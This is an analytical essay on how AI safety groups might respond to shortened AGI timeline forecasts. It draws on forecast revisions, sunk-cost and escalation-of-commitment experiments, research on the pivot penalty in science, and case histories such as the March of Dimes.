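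In November 2026, after several forecasters had moved their timelines to 2027, the AI commentator Zvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a good plan should not presume more time than 2027 would allow, and should have a fallback in case the crucial events come later. A small group may find it hard to do both. It could put most of its staff on quick work while a few keep the old programme going, at a size from which it could expand again.

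### Forecasts that move both ways

A group might also wait because the forecast could change back. Recent history gives it some support. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they reach superintelligence by early 2028. Kokotajlo's own median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Since then, he and Lifland have given these medians for the automated coder:

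| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December figures gave later dates than before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the change more to better modelling than to new evidence. For example, the earlier model had not properly accounted for diminishing returns to software research. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a report in the *Guardian*, quoted the risk expert Malcolm Murray as saying that many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they realized how uneven AI's performance was.

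By April the forecasts had reversed direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can finish. The August figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because by then the forecasters had agreed to assume that AI would develop as fast as technically feasible.

On 5 November, METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was roughly twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher (roughly, an AI that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary) in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028,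 which leaves about the same chance that it will not.

Forecasters on Metaculus also moved their estimates later, then earlier. In February 2025, their median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By June 2026 it had moved to February 2033, and in late October it was November 2030. In late 2024, the median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which sets a lower bar, was December 2026. It moved to June 2028 and then to September 2027. The October figures predate METR's report.

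Suppose a group trains people when the median forecast it follows is at least six years away and tests AI systems otherwise. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a slightly stronger version of the automated coder was 2030, so a group that followed him would have been testing. At the end of December it would have switched to training, and about three months later switched back, perhaps before its new recruiters had finished planning their first course. A group that followed the Metaculus median for general AI would also have tested, trained and tested again, over a longer period. But a group that followed Kokotajlo would have tested throughout, because his median was never more than about five years away.

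Swings in timelines are a reason for patience only if they would repeatedly change which strategy is best for a group, and only if switching takes a lot of time or money. They also hide a steady loss of time. Lifland's median was 2030 in April 2025 and January 2030 in August 2026, so a group watching only the date would have seen almost no change, even though it had 16 fewer months to work. A group also can't justify waiting by saying that the next revision will probably be to a later date, because if it believes that, its median should already be later.

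Several sources give reasons for caution about the November forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think any such errors are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

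A group with these doubts could reasonably wait for more evidence, but if the forecast is right, even six months would be a large part of the time left. Meanwhile, it could take steps that are easy to reverse, such as leaving vacancies unfilled or giving two people a trial project in the new work. It could also write down which results would make it switch, and by when.

If, in early 2026, a group treated forecasts of later dates as proof that its programme had time, it cannot consistently dismiss the November forecasts as noise.

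## Experiments on sunk costs and on admitting error

It is hard to tell whether a charity director who waits for better forecasts is being prudent or protecting a programme she chose herself. In experiments, researchers can randomly vary whether participants chose a failing plan themselves and how much they have already spent on it, then see who sticks with it. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s, and the results are less consistent than the popular idea of the sunk cost fallacy suggests.

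### Responsibility for a bad investment

In Staw (1976), *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, 240 business school students played a financial executive at a company in decline. The company had $10 million to develop either its consumer line or its industrial line. Some students chose between the two, while others read that someone else had chosen. All the students then saw several years of results, in which the chosen line had done either better or worse than the other, and divided another $20 million between the two lines. The chosen line received the most money when it had done badly and the student had picked it. Students who had not made the first choice faced the same future costs and benefits, so if only those mattered, both groups should have divided the money in the same way.

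Later researchers have had trouble repeating this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave a Polish translation of the task to 425 people and analysed 365 of them, after dropping those who had rushed or taken unusually long. Participants gave more money to whichever product was doing well. Having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect on how much they gave, even when that choice had turned out badly.

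Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. They argued that this step was not part of the hypothesis and might just have helped students remember their reasons. But writing down reasons may help commit people to a decision, and AI safety groups do this often, in grant applications and on their websites. The sample was also better suited to finding a general difference between the two groups than Staw's particular pattern, in which responsibility matters mainly after bad results. That pattern would have to be about twice as strong as the general difference for the researchers to have the same chance of detecting it.

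Other attempts have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a 2022 attempt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support for Staw. Among older studies, Białek and colleagues mention one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that did not find it in marketing, and one that found it in German but not Chinese participants. All these tasks used imaginary companies. In 1998, Kirby and Davis ran a rare experiment with real consequences, in which people solved anagrams with a failing strategy. Those who had chosen the strategy themselves put more money into continuing it.

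Being responsible for a choice probably makes some people stay with it when it is failing, but the effect is too unreliable to assume that a particular director is keeping a programme because it was her idea. She might also escalate her commitment to a programme that someone else started. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a test on 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation, but that it can happen without them.

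### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer tested whether past spending in itself affects later behaviour. In 1982, the first 60 people to ask for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre paid $15, $13 or $8, assigned at random. The seller described the lower prices as a promotion. The researchers excluded six people buying as couples, and collected colour-coded stubs at every performance to see who came.

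| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used per buyer, first five plays | Tickets used per buyer, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about a quarter more tickets than those who had paid less. The comparisons were statistically significant only because Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. People who had paid $13 also came no more often than those who had paid $8, although their sunk cost was larger. In the second half of the season, the groups did not differ significantly. If sunk costs generally stop affecting decisions within months, they should affect a group most just after a large outlay, and a training programme that pays for a new cohort every autumn would renew the effect each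 year.

The effect was much larger in a questionnaire. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline that had nearly finished developing a plane that radar could not detect. A rival then began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar, but faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the budget to finish their own plane. When the project had not yet begun and an employee proposed spending $1 million on it, only 10 of 60 students agreed.

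The second group may have doubted that $1 million would buy a good plane, so Arkes and Blumer raised the proposed budget to $10 million. Again, 10 were in favour and 50 against. This made the planes comparable, but the students starting from scratch now had to spend ten times as much as those finishing a plane. It can be right to finish a project that one would not start, such as a half-finished safety standard. Finishing the plane looks wrong here mainly because the rival's was already better.

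Other students read the same two stories and put the chance of financial success at an average of 41% for the nearly finished plane and 34% for the new one. A group that overrated its programme to the same degree would choose wrongly only when its options were close in value. In the earlier invented example, where training is worth 35 units and testing 57, the error would raise training to about 42 units, so the group should still prefer testing. A difference of seven percentage points also seems too small to explain why 85% of students would have built the nearly finished plane and only 17% the new one. Arkes and Blumer think that people continue because stopping would make their earlier spending look wasteful.

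Their story about a printing company fits this explanation. A bankrupt competitor offers the company a press that is 50% faster than its own for $10,000. 49 of 64 students chose to buy it when the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, but only 43 of 81 did when the company had just spent that money on a press of its own. An AI safety group that has recently paid for a new curriculum might similarly pass up a better opportunity because taking it would make the curriculum redundant.

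Another of their results is harder to interpret. Students imagined having bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 one for the same weekend, and expecting to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. But when the story said they had won a radio contest and could choose either trip for free, 44 of 86 still chose the $100 one. These students had no money to recover, so some may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

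Tests of real behaviour have often found weaker sunk cost effects. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, sold a water treatment product door to door in Zambia and found no consistent evidence that paying more made households use it more. Ketel and colleagues (2016), in *Tuition Fees and Sunk-Cost Effects*, gave students random discounts on extra tutorials and found little effect on attendance overall. Białek and colleagues report that Negrini, Riedl and Wibral found the usual sunk cost effect when people responded to hypothetical stories, but the reverse when the same people did a task that measured their behaviour. However, Białek and colleagues also cite penny auctions, in which losing bidders must also pay, as a real setting where people do keep spending because of what they have already spent.

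Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, call escalation of commitment robust and cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, which pooled earlier research on its causes. Most of the pooled studies used hypothetical scenarios, and combining them doesn't make the results more realistic. The evidence doesn't provide a single estimate of the sunk cost effect that would carry over to a charity. It suggests that the effect is strongest in imagined projects close to completion, and often small or absent when people decide how much to use something they have already bought.

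### How observers judge a reversal

Even a director who ignores past spending might worry about how others will see a change of course. Sleesman and colleagues concluded that researchers had neglected such social causes of escalation. Dorison and colleagues studied them in three experiments. In the first, 429 Americans read about a chief executive who had completed 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Readers rated the executive higher on integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35) for finishing the product than for cutting the company's losses. Ratings of ability differed about half as much, and that gap could have been due to chance.

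The second experiment put money at stake. Each of 602 participants could send part of a small sum to someone who had supposedly decided whether to finish the product. The experimenters would triple whatever they sent, and the recipient would choose how much to return. Participants sent 60% of their money to people who had carried on and 47% to people who had stopped.

Nobody has shown that donors react this strongly. If they did, a group that could raise $1 million by keeping its old strategy would raise about $780,000 after dropping it. In the invented example, if benefits fell in proportion to money, testing would then yield about 45 units of benefit instead of 57, still more than the 35 from training. A loss of this size would justify keeping the old strategy only if the new work were less than about 28% better, so it would not excuse a large mismatch between a group's strategy and its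 forecast.

In the third experiment, 1,589 people made the decision themselves. Those who carried on returned slightly more money to their partners, 35% against 31%, so observers had some reason to trust them. But people were no more likely to carry on when they knew their partner would see the choice, which counts against the idea that they did it deliberately to impress someone. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards and follow them even in private. Likewise, a director might feel that dropping a programme would be disloyal even if she isn't thinking about her donors.

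In *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, John, Jeong and colleagues (2019) found that people can also look bad by refusing to change their minds. At a pitch competition, entrepreneurs tended not to back down when challenged with contrary evidence, although those who did impressed investors more. In later experiments, observers saw people who refused to back down as confident but unintelligent, and this affected whether the observers would invest in their ideas or hire them. People could predict these reactions when asked, but still refused to back down because they wanted to save face. Journals have retracted other papers by Francesca Gino, a co-author, over concerns about their data. Those retractions make an independent replication of this paper more desirable, though they are not evidence against it.

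The two sets of results may both be right, because they concern different kinds of reversal. The executive in Dorison and colleagues' story abandoned a commitment, and observers rated him lower mainly on integrity and benevolence. The entrepreneurs had to decide whether to concede a point of fact, and observers judged those who refused to be less intelligent. In Prendergast and Stole's model, a reversal makes a manager look less able because outsiders cannot see why she changed course. The investors could see the evidence, so backing down could make an entrepreneur look better.

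An AI safety group that pivots revises a forecast, which may earn it respect from people who follow the evidence, but it also drops a programme that students, partners or donors were counting on. If this reading is correct, the group would lose less trust by explaining openly why its forecast changed and letting current students finish. A vague announcement about "new priorities" would show observers the broken commitment without the evidence that might excuse it. None of the experiments in this section compares the two announcements.

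Success also affects how observers judge persistence. In Staw and Ross's (1980) *Commitment in an Experimenting Society*, people rated administrators in written scenarios and gave the best ratings to one who kept to a single policy and eventually succeeded. Donors to an AI safety group may never find out which strategy was right. They might admire the group's consistency anyway, or withhold approval while they wait for a success that nobody can measure.

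Pressure from critics can make people less willing to change a policy. In Fox and Staw's *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), business students played administrators, some of whom had insecure jobs or faced resistance to their policy. Both conditions tended to make them hold to the policy more firmly. A director with a year of funding left and a sceptical board faces both, so a blunt demand that she admit her mistake could make her less likely to admit it.

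### What helps people stop

Knowing about sunk costs does not seem to be enough to prevent the sunk cost fallacy. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski trip question to 61 students in an economics class that had covered sunk costs earlier in the semester, and 20 of them chose the more expensive trip. Among 61 psychology students who had never taken economics, 22 chose it. Staff at an AI safety group may therefore commit the fallacy even if they can all define it.

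Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies and found that three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker, setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if the project missed it, and judging people by how they reached a decision rather than by how it turned out. A charity could use any of these. For example, its board could tell the director that her job does not depend on the old forecast having been right.

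The evidence for the third remedy has since weakened. Other researchers tried twice to reproduce the effects of holding people accountable for their process or their outcomes. The first experiment followed the original materials closely, and the second used a stronger version and a larger sample. Neither found an effect of either kind of accountability. Moser, Wolff and Kraft (2013), in *The de-escalation of commitment*, did reduce escalation by telling people, before they decided, that they would have to answer to an unknown audience. This may be hard to copy in AI safety, where a director usually knows her main funder's views and can prepare an answer to suit them.

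Moser and colleagues also found that people gave more nonrational reasons for continuing as escalation went on. A group could look for this in its own records. If it justified a training programme in its 2023 strategy document by the number of researchers the programme would produce, but in its 2026 document by the team's dedication, the original argument may no longer hold.

Setting a minimum target helps only if the target measures the right thing. If a training group promised to close its programme when fewer than half its graduates found safety jobs, a shorter timeline alone would not prompt a review. The group would need a second trigger based on its forecast, such as a set probability that AGI will arrive before its trainees can contribute.

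In three experiments reported in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger et al., 2017), people who planned in advance to think carefully at a critical point were less likely to stick with a failing course. One experiment used a standard escalation task, and two used a task based on poker. An AI safety group could plan to hold a full strategy meeting within two weeks if its median forecast moves by two years or more. A trigger like this takes little effort and leaves the group free to decide that keeping its strategy is right.

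### Replacing the decision-maker

Some experiments support the idea that a successor can change course more easily. *Vicarious entrapment* cites several in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. In *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) studied a working organization and found conditional support for giving the first decision and the later ones to different people. Some distance also helps in questionnaires. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running the company building the radar-proof plane, 41 of 48 (85%) would have finished it, compared with a smaller majority, 37 of 58 (64%), when the story was about another company.

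A successor may also prefer the old work for her own reasons. In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009, *Preference-based escalation*) found that people who had chosen a course of action favoured it more strongly than others did, and that responsibility for the choice had no effect on persistence beyond this preference. People who preferred the course but had not chosen it reinvested about as much as those who had.

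This matters for how a board picks its next director. If it promotes the head of training, she may believe in training as firmly as the founder did, so her refusal to change strategy would do little to rule out reputation as the founder's reason for refusing. An outsider with no attachment to the programme would be a better test, and perhaps a better choice if the group needs to change, though she would take longer to learn how it works.

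Sunk costs can also influence new directors who didn't incur them. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with a total of 6,076 participants, some of them on costs that someone else had incurred. In one scenario, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because another person had put time, effort and money into it. A new director may feel the same about a curriculum that the founder spent five years writing, or about a donor's $5 million, even if the donor has asked for nothing. Staff who seem to be under pressure from donors may therefore be reluctant to waste a gift, and talking to the donor might remove that reluctance.

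### From the laboratory to an AI safety group

Most of these experiments tested one person at a time, often a student, for less than an hour. AI safety groups have boards, senior staff and funders, any of whom can object to a plan or help keep it going. Bazerman and colleagues (1984) studied escalation in groups because individuals rarely make important decisions alone. Colleagues might catch a director's mistake, but they might also share her attachment to the programme, having joined because they believed in it.

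Participants also usually have no history of similar decisions. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that an earlier failure affected how managers handled the next project, and that the effect depended on whether they had persisted too long or given up too early. Leaders in AI safety have made both mistakes. A director who once closed a promising programme because of an alarming forecast may be slower to act on the next forecast, and Staw's task would not detect this.

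The biggest difference between these experiments and the situation of an AI safety group is the feedback. Staw's students could see that one product was losing money, and the airline's managers knew that a rival had a better plane. A shortened timeline gives a group no such feedback, so its position is in some ways closer to that of the students whose chosen product had done well. Even if Staw's result replicated perfectly, it would therefore not show that people react the same way to a changed forecast. The lack of feedback could weaken inertia, because the group has no failure to justify, or strengthen it, because nothing forces the group to reconsider its strategy.

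An experiment closer to the problem could ask real donors to judge a fictional training group's annual report. In one version, the group continues its programme despite a shorter timeline. In another, it switches to testing AI systems because the forecasts have changed. A third version makes the same switch but adds that the group should have made it two years earlier. The difference in funding between the first two would measure how much the group loses by changing course, and the difference between the last two would measure how much more it loses by admitting a mistake. The field has few large funders, so the researchers would probably have to recruit smaller donors as well.

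## Records of scientists, charities and firms whose circumstances changed

Many scientists, charities and firms have left records of whether they changed direction when their circumstances changed, and of how it went. These cases are more realistic than the experiments, but nobody was randomly assigned to change direction, so those who did may already have differed from those who didn't. Most were also responding to something that had already happened, such as a vaccine working or a pandemic spreading, whereas an AI safety group that shortens its timeline is responding to a forecast.

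### What it costs a scientist to move

If expertise ties people to their old work, they should do worse when they leave their specialty. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, analysing 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and 1.8 million US patents from 1980 to 2015.

The pivot score measures how far a researcher has moved by comparing the journals she cites in a new paper with those she cited over the previous three years. It is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is 0 if she cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if the lists have no journal in common. For example, if her earlier papers cited journals A, B and C 10, 10 and 0 times, and the new paper cites them 0, 10 and 10 times, multiplying the counts journal by journal and adding the results gives 100. Dividing that by the product of the lists'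 vector lengths, which is 200, gives a similarity of 0.5 and therefore a pivot score of 0.5. For patents, the score uses technology classes instead of journals.

Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Hill and colleagues call this drop the pivot penalty. They find it in nearly every field and in patents, and it has grown over the past five decades. It also appears when they judge patents by how the owner's share price moved on the day of issue, so it does not depend on citations.

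A drop from 7.4% to 2.2% is large enough to change what an AI safety group should do. Suppose some theorists have the same forecast as the training group in the earlier invented example, so their own work has a 35% chance of being ready before AGI and tests of current AI systems have a 95% chance. Suppose also that a success in either field is equally valuable if it comes in time. If testing is as far from their old work as the measure allows, and they suffer the whole drop, they will have about 30 successes in testing for every 100 they would have had in theory. About 28 of the testing successes would come in time, compared with 35 of those in theory, so they should stay. But if more than about a tenth of the drop has causes other than the move itself, they should switch.

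During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers from many fields turned to a plainly urgent topic. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 papers from 2020 that mention the disease in the title or abstract. Some researchers moved much further from their earlier work than others to write about it, with three examples making pivots of 0.18, 0.51 and 0.95. Papers on COVID-19 did well on average because so many people were reading about the disease, but they had less impact the further their authors had moved. An urgent topic can therefore make up for only some of the penalty for pivoting. When AI timelines shorten, some safety researchers will find that the newly important work is close to what they already do, while others will have to start almost from nothing. A funder that asks everyone to respond in the same way would ignore this difference.

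People early in their careers have less expertise to lose, but changing fields seems to set them back too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined applicants to doctoral programmes at one university, which admitted 15.0% of them. Applicants who made an average-sized move from their earlier discipline were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted, after controlling for grades and demographics. Students who enrolled after such a move graduated at a rate 10.7% lower. The study found no reliable evidence that they made up for this with unusually high-impact papers.

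These figures are much smaller than the drop in high-impact papers, though admission and graduation are different outcomes, and an average move is smaller than the largest possible one. They suggest that a training group switching to a different kind of student or subject has little reason to worry about the studies its students have already done, though its staff have more to lose.

### How much of the penalty is selection

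Researchers may leave a field because their work there is going badly. Their later papers might then have had little impact in any field, and the comparison would overstate the penalty for moving. Comparing each researcher's papers with others by the same person removes lasting differences in ability, and the penalty remains. But this does not account for researchers who move just as they run out of ideas.

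Hill and colleagues therefore looked for researchers whom outside events had pushed to change direction. They matched 13,455 retracted papers to their database and followed other scientists who had built on that work. After the retractions, these scientists moved further from their earlier research than similar scientists did, and their impact fell. They had not chosen when to move, so a personal slump is unlikely to explain the fall. But a retraction also damages work these scientists had already done, which could account for part of it.

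The retractions may be the closest parallel in this section to a shortened timeline. A biologist can have a productive laboratory and good results when a retraction elsewhere makes her line of work less valuable. A training group whose graduates all find jobs is in a similar position when forecasts change, but the biologist can read the retraction notice, while the group has only a probability that may change again.

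Patents are another check because, as Hill and colleagues point out, companies often assign inventors to a research direction, so many move because of their employer's priorities. The penalty for these inventors is less likely to reflect their own choice, although managers might give unfamiliar projects to the people they can most easily spare.

Politics has also forced some scientists to change topics. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) compares US scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues with those who hadn't, before and after relations between the two countries worsened. Those with Chinese collaborators had more trouble getting funding and shifted their topics more, and their citation impact declined for a sustained period. Changing topics was associated with lower impact, but because the same scientists also had trouble getting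 funding, the comparison can't be used to separate the harm done by each. The paper suggests that changing topics might still hurt because scientists have trouble producing valuable ideas outside the area they know, and because new audiences may be slow to recognize their work.

Those two reasons call for different remedies. If a theory group's first safety tests are poor, it needs training or better staff. If the tests are good but nobody at an AI company has heard of the group, it needs introductions, perhaps from an established testing group that publishes the first results with it. A director who sees only that the new work has had little effect could wrongly conclude that her staff lack the skill.

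Selection can also hide part of the penalty for changing fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* argues that if admissions committees are good at choosing students who will finish, the students who pivoted and still got in were better than most who pivoted, so the true penalty is larger than it looks. Comparisons of published papers have a similar problem, because they leave out anyone who tries a new field for two years and publishes nothing there. Hill and colleagues report that larger pivots are less likely to end in publication.

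In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of the working paper raises further explanations for the pivot penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and thinks the paper underexplores the benefits of pivoting. Work in a new area may take longer to gain recognition. A university planning over decades could wait for that, but a group that expects AGI within three years would gain little from a reward that arrives in year seven, so the early penalty is the one that matters to it.

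None of these studies can show how much of the drop is due to selection. The penalties after retractions make it unlikely that selection explains all of it, and the biases could make the estimated loss too large or too small, so a group should treat the loss from a distant move as real but its size as very uncertain. In the example of the theorists, this uncertainty alone leaves the answer open.

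The measure also fits AI safety poorly. It treats a preprint server much like a journal, and AI researchers cite many preprints. Someone could move from interpretability to testing AI systems and score close to 0, because researchers in both fields post their papers on the same server. A move from research to lobbying would barely register, since lobbyists write few papers. The most useful result of a safety test might be that a company delays a release, which earns no citations.

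A group, unlike an individual, can hire people who already do the new work. The penalty for individuals persists across different patterns of collaboration, so adding a colleague to a paper doesn't fully solve the problem. Hiring a whole team might, but then the group has to decide what to do with its current staff. Their expertise contributes to inertia only if they have a say in the decision, as they do in most small nonprofits.

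### How much money it takes to change a topic

Hill and colleagues measure what happens to researchers after they change topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, asked how much money it takes to get them to change. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, sometimes invites proposals on topics it chooses. Myers examined which scientists applied, how close each invitation was to their earlier work, and how much money was on offer.

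The similarity of a scientist's existing work to the topic affected whether she applied far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A scientist at the 80th percentile already works on something closer to the topic than four in five of her colleagues do, but she was far less likely to apply than the few who were practically doing the work already.

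The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The published abstract gives no figure and states only that even a small change requires a substantial amount of money, so the $1 million is better treated as a rough indication.

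The amount of money needed to get scientists to change topic reflects how reluctant they are, whatever the reason. Some may lack the skills or equipment for the new topic. Others may enjoy their present work or think of themselves as the kind of scientist who does it, and some probably expect reviewers to prefer a specialist. Myers' result is as compatible with the identity explanation as with the expertise explanation. A funder could test which is right by offering to pay for retraining. The offer should make scientists who lack the skills more willing to switch, but not those who don't want to be a different kind of scientist.

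Targeted grants can be worth the money even when switching costs are high. Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, and it appears that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. A funder that wanted more tests of AI systems might do well to announce a generous programme, which would probably attract people who already do similar work. The funder could get its tests even if few theorists applied and every theory group stayed as it was, so the number of theorists who switched would be a poor measure of the programme's success.

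There are two reasons to expect AI safety groups to change direction more readily than the scientists in Myers' data. Many of their staff took the job because they care about the outcome, so a convincing argument might bring about some of the change that required money at NIH. And a nonprofit that gets most of its income from one funder can hardly ignore a change in that funder's priorities, whereas a laboratory with several grants can ignore a call for proposals.

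Myers studied money offered for new work, whereas a restricted grant holds a group to work it has already agreed to do. There seems to be no good quantitative study of whether restricted grants, or dependence on a few donors, make nonprofits slower to change their programmes. Researchers who study how concentrated nonprofits' income is have mostly examined growth and financial stability. These don't show how readily a group changes its programmes, since its income can be very stable precisely because it never changes.

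A funder could fill part of this gap from its own files by comparing groups whose restricted grants ended in the months before forecasts shortened with groups whose grants still had two years to run. The end dates were set long before, so they should have little to do with how flexible each group is. If the groups whose grants had ended changed course much more often, the restrictions were probably holding the others back. If both changed equally rarely, something else is keeping them on their old strategies, and lifting the restrictions would achieve little.

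### A charity that outlived its mission

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, the disease it was named for. It raised money from millions of small donors through a campaign called the March of Dimes, and it paid for much of the work on Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. In April 1955, the scientists who had evaluated the trial announced that the vaccine worked, and the disease the foundation had been created to fight began to disappear.

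In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills described the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis after the introduction of the polio vaccine. He thought the charity was more likely to find a new goal than to dissolve. In 1958 it announced that it would work on birth defects and arthritis, and it shortened its name to the National Foundation. In 1959 it hired Virginia Apgar, the doctor who had devised the standard test of a newborn's health, to run its work on birth defects. It later dropped arthritis to concentrate on birth defects. Basil O'Connor, its president since the beginning, led it throughout the change.

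The foundation changed its purpose even though its narrow mission was printed on every letter and its founder had spent nearly twenty years on the old cause. Most AI safety groups have vaguer mission statements, which should be even less of an obstacle. Much of an organization can also survive a change of purpose. The foundation kept its volunteers and its way of raising money, which were its rarest assets, and brought in new scientific expertise from outside.

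But O'Connor did not face several of the obstacles that might hold back an AI safety group. The charity had so many small donors that no single one could veto the new goal. He did not have to admit a mistake, because the old strategy had clearly succeeded, and for the same reason nobody could call the change premature. A director who gives up a training programme because AGI might come in 2027 has no such success to point to, and if she is wrong, the field will be short of researchers in the 2030s.

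A less flattering explanation is that an organization may change its purpose readily because its members are attached to the organization itself. The foundation could have closed in 1958 and left its volunteers to join other charities, and it is hard to know whether children would have been better or worse off. A group that pivots readily therefore does not necessarily put its goal first. An AI safety group that took up whatever funders currently wanted would look highly adaptable and meet none of the conditions for inertia, while doing work it was badly suited to.

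The March of Dimes is famous partly because it survived, and charities that tried the same thing and failed are harder to find. Debra Minkoff's *Bending with the Wind* (1999) is a better guide to the general pattern because it follows national women's and racial minority organizations in the United States from 1955 to 1985, including groups that closed during that period. Whether a group changed its strategy depended both on its own characteristics and on the political and financial conditions around it. These organizations are closer to AI safety's advocacy groups than a medical charity is, because they too had to choose between providing services and pressing for political change. But they were responding to laws, protests and funding that already existed. An AI safety group that expects AGI in 2027 and waits for equally visible openings may have no time left to use them.

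### New money and old routines

A group can also spend a great deal of money responding to a change and still fail to adapt. In a 2005 paper, Clark Gilbert distinguished two kinds of inertia to explain why newspapers had run their websites like printed papers: resource rigidity, a failure to change where the money goes, and routine rigidity, a failure to change how the organization works once it has the money. When newspaper managers saw the internet as a threat, they found money for it, which reduced resource rigidity. But the threat made routine rigidity worse, as managers kept decisions in fewer hands, experimented less and fell back on what they already had.

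For example, a donor might give a training nonprofit $2 million to respond to short timelines by briefing government officials. The group sincerely wants to do this. It opens applications in the spring, selects a cohort in the summer, starts a twelve-week reading course in the autumn, and reports to the donor how many people finished. Few officials can spare twelve weeks, and the law they needed advice on passes in July, before the course starts. Because the group put a third of its budget into policy, anyone who judged it by its spending would conclude that it had changed strategy.

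This differs from the group that relabels its old programme to please a donor, because here both the money and the intention are new. A board would have to check the calendar, hiring criteria and measures of success to detect it. If all three are the same for the briefings as for the student courses, the group has probably kept its old routines despite changing its goal.

Gilbert's remedy was to put the new work in a separate unit. The parent organization could feel threatened enough to fund the work, while the people in the unit treated it as an opportunity and experimented.

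Later evidence supports only part of Gilbert's account. König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to replicate it with companies in book retailing and telecommunications, and found cases it could not explain. FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* lists this study as the only replication of Gilbert's paper, with a mixed outcome.

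König and colleagues proposed that "threat" and "opportunity" each combine a belief about whether the change will bring a loss or a gain with a belief about how much control managers have over it. According to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, Gilbert held that a sense of threat was both necessary and sufficient to free up money. The newer cases suggest that the prospect of a loss frees up money only when managers feel they have moderate control. The prospect of a gain can also free up money, if managers think the change really matters to them and feel strongly that they can control it. Managers who expect a loss and feel they have little control keep their existing pattern of spending, which also makes their routines more rigid.

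This last combination seems to match the position of a small AI safety group in late 2026. Its staff read that AI may automate AI research next year and that the outcome could be catastrophic, and they know that a few large companies will make most of the decisions. If König and colleagues are right, a more alarming forecast could make such a group less likely to change. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this group from one that did not believe the forecast.

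A funder who wanted the group to change its strategy might then get further by making the new task smaller than by repeating how urgent it is. "Write three tests that one company could run on its next model by March" offers more sense of control than "Help prevent a catastrophe in 2027." A separate unit may help for the same reason. König and colleagues found that such a unit develops its own identity, which gives its members a sense of control and lets them see something to gain. Two people from a training group who spend six months testing AI systems, with their own budget and project name, might come back with a different idea of what the group can do. In a staff of eight, though, two people cannot be very separate from the rest.

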